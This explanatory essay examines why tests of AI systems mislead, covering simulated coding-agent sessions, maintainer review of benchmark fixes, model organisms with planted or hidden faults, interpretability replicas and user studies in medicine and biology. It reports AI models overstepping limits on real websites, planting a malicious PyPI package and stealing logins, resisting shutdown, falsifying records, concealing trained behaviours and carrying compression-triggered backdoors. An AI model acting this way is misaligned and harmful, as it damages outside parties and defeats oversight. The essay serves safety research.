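OpenAI had a harder environment to copy. Williams and colleagues had an unreleased model continue about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex, while a second model simulated the tools' responses. They sampled only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, so they may have left out some of the hardest to reconstruct.

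The researchers gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any error or lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where many commands could actually run
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services, to work out what a request would probably have returned

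With all four kinds of help, OpenAI's judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them and close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind also improved realism by itself. However, the original session is less useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one, and developers may most need a forecast in those sessions.

A simulation can look real and still predict badly. Suppose a real agent deletes someone's files in one session out of 1,000, always after an unusual server error that the simulator never produces. If the simulator reproduced the other 999 sessions perfectly, the judge would pick the simulated session as the real one 49.95% of the time, yet the simulation would predict no deletions. Conversely, if the simulator put a stray space in every reply, a good judge could spot every simulated session, but the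 agent might still misbehave exactly as often as in real use.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that when AI models generate images or video of what will happen after an action, a convincing picture may hide mistakes about physics or cause and effect.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case, because the simulator had the original sessions and nothing in the setup would lead the model far from them. Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 but did not compare the forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI's later forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence, because monitoring of real use inside the company confirmed it.

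### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Even if a coding agent works in a perfect copy of a project, researchers still have to decide whether it succeeded. They usually run automated tests on its code, but the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts expect more than passing tests.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests to decide whether a model has fixed each problem. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

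The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so their judgement is an inconsistent standard. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, which by this standard is a false clearance risk of about 50%.

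The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But METR's main conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment, because the gap is larger without it, at about 35 points.

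Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which a maintainer could ask the author to fix. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or, despite passing the tests, failed to solve the original problem. A company that wants working code for a prototype may not mind poor style or ignored conventions, in which case its false clearance risk would be lower than METR's figure.

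Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR found this in one of the 27 problems it checked, which is reassuring, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly one in five.

METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks. METR's smaller 2025 comparison used one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two studies can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

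### Tests that reached real websites

Some of the problems with copies disappear when an agent works on the real internet, but then other people bear the risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things its model Claude did on real websites that it should not have done. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

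Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. The case involving the form may have been the most awkward, since *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

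The suspension protects outsiders, but it also makes this kind of behaviour harder to find. Claude could exploit the flaw because it existed on a real server. A copy of the web would have offered the same opportunity only if its developers had thought to include a similar flaw, along with the paywalls, forms and link shorteners. Developers can add these now that they know about them, but the next unexpected behaviour may depend on another feature of the real web that nobody has copied.

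Containment can also fail without anyone noticing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four earlier incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic did not find one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and found none of similar severity.

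In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a website where programmers share and download Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation, but later concluded that the model had played down strong evidence that it wasn't in one. When researchers replayed parts of the session with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

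Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident, a rare chance to compare a proxy with a real event. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so the simulation reproduced the behaviour. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, but only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time. The 30% could therefore overstate the danger if they would behave better on the real internet. The lower rate is little reassurance if they would make the same mistake as Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real use.

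Some arrangements fall between a sealed copy and full access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would let developers count attempts at much lower risk, but they would not learn what the agent would have done next or whether it would have stopped on its own. Read-only access, which OpenAI gave its tool simulator, should prevent an agent from submitting a form, but it may not prevent the agent from exploiting a flawed server, because an ordinary page request is sometimes enough to do that.

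Testers can also use real systems that they control and whose failure would do little harm. Drug trials expose people to risk only with their consent, but the owners of the websites that Claude misused had not agreed to take part in a test. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their agents to approved lights and isolated equipment. This gave them results from real devices without harmful failures, but they had to leave out heaters and locks, where wrongly judging an agent safe would matter most.

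## Smaller and specially trained models as stand-ins for the deployed one

Researchers sometimes have to replace the AI model itself rather than its surroundings. They may study a smaller model if the real one doesn't exist yet, a model in which they have planted a fault if nobody knows what is wrong with the real one, or a simplified replica if the real one is too complicated to inspect.

### Using small models to plan large ones

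Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so developers choosing among 20 collections of training text compare them on small models first. This can work very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

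*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to choose a mix of training data, such as the shares of web text and code. Developers train many small models, each on a different mix, and test them all. They then fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its mix, search for the mix with the best predicted score, and train the large model on it.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often the better of two text collections for training a small model is also the better one for training a large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, on each of 25 collections, and tested them on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. With small models of 150 million parameters, the same collection was better at both sizes in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

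Two other studies reported rank correlations instead. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 collections, and Chen and colleagues compared different mixes of 24 topics. The table's last column converts their correlations into approximate shares of pairs ranked correctly, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Study | Small models (parameters) | Large models (parameters) | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
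|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million | 1 billion | Not used | About 80% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, usual settings | 70 to 125 million | 774 million | Below 0.75 | Below 78% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, very low learning rate | 70 to 125 million | 774 million | Above 0.92 | Above 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.73 | About 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 million or more | 1 billion | Above 0.89 | Above 86% |

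Chen and colleagues call models with one million parameters unreliable for these decisions, yet these models did almost as well as the much larger ones that Magnusson and colleagues used. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because collections that differ a lot are easier to rank. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) also presents tiny models more favorably, reporting that a simple formula fitted to 512 of them recovered most of the ranking at larger sizes, perhaps because combining so many results averages out some of the noise.

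The large models in these comparisons are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues used their method to develop the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the agreement they measured covers only models with up to one billion parameters.

### Why rankings reverse

One collection of text can be better for small models and another for large ones. Developers often measure a model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Magnusson and colleagues use a standard formula for how loss falls as computing power *C* increases:

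*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

Suppose that α is 0.3 for two collections, X and Y, that *E* is 2.6 for X and 2.4 for Y, and that *A* is 1.0 for X and 1.3 for Y. X gives the lower loss when *C* is 1 (3.6 against 3.7), but Y does when *C* is 1,000 (2.56 against 2.73), so a comparison at the small size would pick the wrong collection. Fitting the formula at several sizes should reveal this, but none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried gave better decisions than ranking models of one size with the same amount of computation.

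Training settings can also reverse a ranking. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on two versions of a web collection, one with stricter removal of duplicated text. The looser version produced the better model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

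They explain this by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step improves the model by roughly *a*η − *b*η², where *a* measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction and *b* measures how much overshooting reduces the improvement. Suppose *a* is 1.0 and *b* is 4 for one collection of text, and *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 2 for another. The first collection improves the model more at a learning rate of 0.01, but the second improves it more at 0.1.

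Developers tune a large model's learning rate to its training data, but they usually compare small models at a single fixed rate, so the comparison can favour whichever data collection suits that rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend a very low rate, at which overshooting hardly matters, and this produced the higher correlation in the table. With the usual rate, choosing from the top few collections could leave the large model with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. On the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 22% less probability on average.

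Tests on small models can also miss abilities that only larger models have, but part of the problem may be how researchers measure those abilities. If a task has ten steps and a small model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts. A larger model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35%. The success rate seems to jump from almost nothing, even though skill at each step may have improved gradually as models grew.

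Magnusson and colleagues also tried a more sensitive measure, the probability that a small model assigns to the correct answer. On two coding tests that were too hard for the small models to pass, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from near chance to about 80%. It did not help with two mathematics tests.

A developer could similarly measure the probability that a small model gives to a dangerous answer, even if the model never produces that answer. But these studies measured ability rather than safety, so they don't show that such forecasts would hold. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can't establish whether a result extends to larger ones, so someone has to train larger models and check.

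### Planting a fault on purpose

When a model's misbehavior is unplanned, researchers may not know its cause. MIT Technology Review (2026) describes claims that Google's Gemini had prevented people from switching it off in a simulated task. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, it complied.

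When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what a detection tool should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason to study planted faults, since the truth about naturally occurring ones is often unknown. Models with planted faults can therefore serve as a reference set, much like drugs known to injure the liver.

Researchers call these models "model organisms", a term that blurs some useful distinctions in biology. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the lab mouse, that is convenient to study, well understood and related to humans. The nearest AI equivalent is a normally trained model that many people study, such as one of Google's open Gemma models. A knockout is an animal with one gene disabled to reveal what the gene does. AI researchers do something similar when they leave out one stage of training, such as safety training.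 A disease model is an animal that researchers breed or engineer to develop something like a human disease.

Most AI models with planted faults most closely resemble disease models and share their weakness. A mouse engineered to get cancer is usually young and otherwise healthy, while many human cancers arise in old people with weak immune systems. The Transmitter's *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (2026) raises a related objection to neuroscientists calling artificial networks model organisms, because these networks lack the shared evolutionary history that helps findings in animals apply to people.

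Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts these AI models by purpose. Worst-case models make a safety method's task as hard as possible. Natural models come from a realistic change to training and show that a failure could plausibly arise. Constructed models have the feared trait trained into them, however artificially, so researchers can learn how such a model behaves.

The argument for worst-case models is that a tool that finds a well-hidden planted fault should also find a real one that is less well hidden. A commenter on Ward's post objected that researchers can only hope the planted fault is harder to find, and that such models can show that a failure exists but never rule one out. The reply was that researchers need good reasons to believe the planted fault is harder to find. Experiments with planted faults show how hard this is to establish.

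### How the method of planting changes the result

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one behaviour and was trained not to admit it. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one of the guesses was correct in 35.5% of attempts when it used ordinary chat, and in 58% when it used the best additional tool, which collects the tested version's continuations of many varied texts.

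That average combines two very different success rates. The researchers planted the behaviours in half of the models by training them on documents that describe the behaviour, and in the other half by training them on example conversations. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in about 85% of attempts on the document-trained models, and the average implies a rate of only about 31% on the others. Both halves had the same 14 behaviours, so a tool's apparent sensitivity depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model without any.

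Planting a fault can damage a model in other ways too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. The models' general chat quality score had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked for an explanation, so an investigator could learn nothing by questioning them.

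Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models with a gentler method, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and this restored much of the general ability the models had lost. The researchers then tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. Its success at uncovering the hidden rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, its success also correlated with general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.47 to 0.90). Testing on damaged models may therefore have made the tool look less effective than it would be on a healthy one.

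Errors in the other direction are also possible. In the second set, training on documents left traces in some models' internal activity that made the planted behaviour easier to identify. A tool that exploits those traces might fail on a fault that arose in ordinary training. This undermines the simple argument for worst-case models, because a model can be harder to examine than a real one in some ways and easier in others.

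Wang, Bau and Wallace propose checking that a model with a planted fault misbehaves only when it should, keeps its general abilities and otherwise produces natural output. They also blend its parameters *W*f with the original model's *W*0:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*0 + *qW*f

Lowering *q* brings the model closer to normal but also weakens the fault. These checks would remove obvious damage, but they measure realism by similarity to the original model. A fault that arises naturally may come with other changes, so the most realistic faulty model isn't necessarily the one closest to the original.

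The kind of training can also bias an estimate of risk. Researchers often test whether a model would reveal private data from its main training by including several copies of the data in a short extra round of training. König and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the risk, because models tend to forget material that appeared only once, early in their main training. Developers who relied on the result might sacrifice performance for protection they didn't need.

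### Testing whether findings carry over

Some faults spread well beyond what researchers trained into a model. MIT Technology Review describes experiments in which models trained to write insecure code, including GPT-4o, then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers at OpenAI got similar results by training models to give bad legal or car advice. They traced the behaviour to ten parts of the model that seemed to represent toxic or sarcastic characters.

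This effect, called emergent misalignment, is one of Ward's examples of a natural model organism, because nobody trained the models to misbehave so broadly. It also appears with other training material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, narrowly trained in medicine, finance and sport, on 168 prompts outside those subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

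Ward recommends this kind of repetition. If several independent ways of creating a fault lead to the same behaviour, that behaviour is less likely to be a side effect of one method. The three models are good evidence that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. Because they were trained in similar ways, their agreement is weaker evidence about faults that arise in other ways. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an early argument for this research, proposes more demanding tests, in which researchers could look for a fault that appears under normal training and then for one that survives training designed to prevent it.

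Detection tools have passed fewer tests of this kind. AuditBench shows that a tool may work on one kind of planted fault and not another, but it includes no faults that arose on their own. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiments, which planted hidden pathways inside models. The researchers designed three of the four kinds of pathway to be visible to one of their detectors, and they say near-perfect scores on these are not evidence of real-world reliability. That detector failed in almost every setting on the fourth, more realistic kind.

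Calculator hacking, a behavior GPT-5.1 learned in training, would make a useful test case for detection tools because nobody planted it and OpenAI knows how often it happened in real use. Researchers could run a tool on several versions of the model, some with the behavior and some without, to measure the tool's sensitivity and specificity. They would need many such natural faults for a precise estimate, and developers may be reluctant to share models that have them.

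### Replicas built for inspection

Anthropic's replicas, which Futurism compared to organoids, are meant to show how an existing model works. According to MIT Technology Review, the company builds a second, more transparent model with a sparse autoencoder and trains it to respond much like the original. The replica is too inefficient to replace the original in everyday use.

A language model's internal state is a list of numbers, and a single number may help represent several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately rebuilds the original from it. Because so few entries are nonzero at once, researchers can often work out what each represents.

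Researchers can measure a replica's faithfulness by putting the rebuilt numbers back into the original model and seeing how much its predictions suffer. A common score is

(*L*0 − *L*r)/(*L*0 − *L*)

where *L* is the original model's loss, *L*r is its loss with the rebuilt numbers, and *L*0 is its loss with that part of the model switched off. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 95%. That sounds nearly perfect, but a rise of 0.4 in loss means that the model gives the correct next piece of text about a third less probability on average.

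A replica could score 99.9% and still lack an important mechanism. The score is an average over ordinary text, so a mechanism that matters in one conversation out of 100,000 barely affects it. The replica may also reach the same answers in a different way, just as a pupil who has memorised the multiplication table gives the same answers as one who can multiply, but only for numbers in the table.

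Researchers can test a finding from a replica by changing the original. In 2024, Anthropic identified a part of Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased that part's activity, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every reply and even claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that the finding holds in Claude itself, although it doesn't show that the researchers found everything Claude uses to process information about bridges.

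Nanda objects that Anthropic is only learning about the "clone models", not the more complicated ones that people use. That seems too strong for findings that researchers have confirmed in the original model, but fair for the rest. Sparse autoencoders also gave AuditBench's investigator little help with any type of model. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator may fail to use good evidence from a tool, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the replicas were inaccurate.

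Some researchers now think they can do without replicas. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons, the small units that make up its layers, are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, suggests that roughly 90% of the units have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these percentages depend on what counts as one job.

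*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons will be active. This is a stronger check than whether a description sounds plausible. If the results hold up, researchers could avoid the errors that come from building a replica, but they would still have to work out how thousands of understandable neurons combine to produce a rare failure.

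### From the tested model to the deployed system

Even when researchers test the real model, people may end up using a different version, because the developer may train the model further after the test, compress it, rewrite its standing instructions or add filters.

Further training can greatly change a model's behavior. After safety training, OpenAI's o3 almost stopped falsifying records in a test. But further training can also make a model less safe, as emergent misalignment shows for narrow training on bad material. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless material could weaken a chat model's refusal of dangerous requests. A company that adapts a model for its own customers therefore can't assume the original developer's test results still apply.

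Standing instructions can determine whether a fault appears. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. The planted behaviour appeared when the instructions told the model that it was PRISM-4, so a tester who left out that line might have missed the fault.

Compression usually means storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 at four bits. The rounding normally changes behaviour only slightly. However, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user compresses it. Testing only the full-precision version can therefore miss a danger, but because this fault was planted, the result doesn't show how often ordinary compression creates one.

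A filter's effect depends on the model it is paired with. Suppose a model produces 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and a filter catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. A new version produces only 20, but they are subtler, so the filter catches only 40% and 12 get through. The system has become slightly worse although the model has improved, and a developer would discover this only by testing the new model and the filter together.

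## A model tested alone and the same model used by people

A developer can test a model with its filters, tools and standing instructions in place and still leave out the people who will use it. Users decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. An organoid test similarly leaves out the rest of the body.

### Medical advice for 1,298 people

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (preprint April 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026), tested whether the public can use that knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other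 doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

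The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model, and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. Releasing one of these models as a medical adviser because of its score alone would have been a false clearance.

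The scoring may partly explain the gap in naming conditions. A response counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap in choosing an action is smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

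| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models alone and the strongest in conversation, although the small differences in conversation could be due to chance.

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers. The success rate is roughly the product of two shares:

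(conversations that mention a relevant condition) × (people who then include it) = 0.69 × 0.50 = 0.345

The second share may be even lower than 0.50, because some people could have thought of the condition themselves.

The first loss occurred largely because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for missing details because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

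The second loss occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

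### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the rates for real people.

The simulated scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. If they had matched the human scores, a line fitted through the two sets would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Each line was based on only ten scenarios, but the upper ends of the margins of error were still well below 1.

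*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping customer service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

Most simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Telling one simulator how real customers behave made some of its behavior more human, but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

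A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were also worse proxies for some groups, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

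Real users may also disagree with the automated score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Automated code tests have a similar weakness, since project maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass them.

Simulated users can still help developers find faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients for testing health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The researchers based these patients on real conversations and checked them with local teams. Fewer failures reached real users as a result, but the researchers still consider live monitoring necessary. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

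### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leaving out the user can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

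Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory run by the research group Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading language models. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

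Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Because so few people succeeded, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the study to estimate the effect on a typical task.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on paper or a computer.

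| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on written and computer tasks | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Typical laboratory task, estimated | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first ratio compares odds, while the others compare success rates, so it looks somewhat too large beside them. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, which still means language models clearly helped novices much more with written problems than they appear to have helped in the laboratory.

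Both studies included users, so the absence of users can't explain why their results differed. The written problems didn't involve laboratory work, which requires manual skills and the ability to recognise when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show what to do. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from laboratory work itself.

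The user does help explain a second gap, between models alone and novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models beat the best model alone, so adding a person does not always lower the score.

Language models may still have helped people in the laboratory trial. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the estimated probability that models help with a typical task is 85.5%. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

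Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. The 27% forecast was clearly too high, since the 95% confidence interval for four successes out of 77 only reaches about 13%. But the forecasts also implied that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's confidence interval for this ratio includes that value.

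### Newer models and what they could change

These results may be out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions or give clearer recommendations, and people may have become better at using them. We therefore can't assume that the gap of about 60 percentage points in naming conditions applies to a current model.

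But a stronger model's score alone can't show how much the gap has narrowed. The models in the medical study already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested alone, so a newer model could improve that score by at most five points. Its users might still succeed a third of the time, or nine times in ten. Even if the new model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, only half of its users would name one, about the same rate as in the control group, if they overlooked it as often as before.

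How researchers pose the questions can also change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines a study that used cases written by doctors and found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In a partial replication, more natural questions raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and forcing models to choose from lettered options caused some of the failures. These experiments also used written cases, so they don't show how patients would fare with ChatGPT Health.

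Newer studies with people are more encouraging, but none uses current models and the general public to repeat the medical-advice study's comparison. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds. They corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of safety stops extends to about 3.7%. The study took place at one hospital, and without a comparison group it doesn't show whether patients were better off.

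Trained users seem to benefit more clearly. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without it 32.4%. Medical students know which details matter and can judge a suggestion, and the public lost information at both of these steps. But training doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions without warning them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall but also led to false reliance.

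*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the trial of mid-2025 models for laboratory work. It is still an open question whether current models give novices substantially more help in a laboratory, and higher scores on written tests can't answer it.

### Testing with large panels of users

Developers release models faster than researchers can run long trials. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory study, points out in an essay for METR (2026) that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do. Between trials, developers would rely on the written tests. This makes sense only if developers can tighten safeguards after a release,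 which they can't do once people have downloaded a model.

Studies of chatbots can be much cheaper. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total, and collected their data in less than eight weeks. Recruitment, ethical review and analysis cost extra, but cost is still a weak reason for a company to release a medical chatbot without testing it on people.

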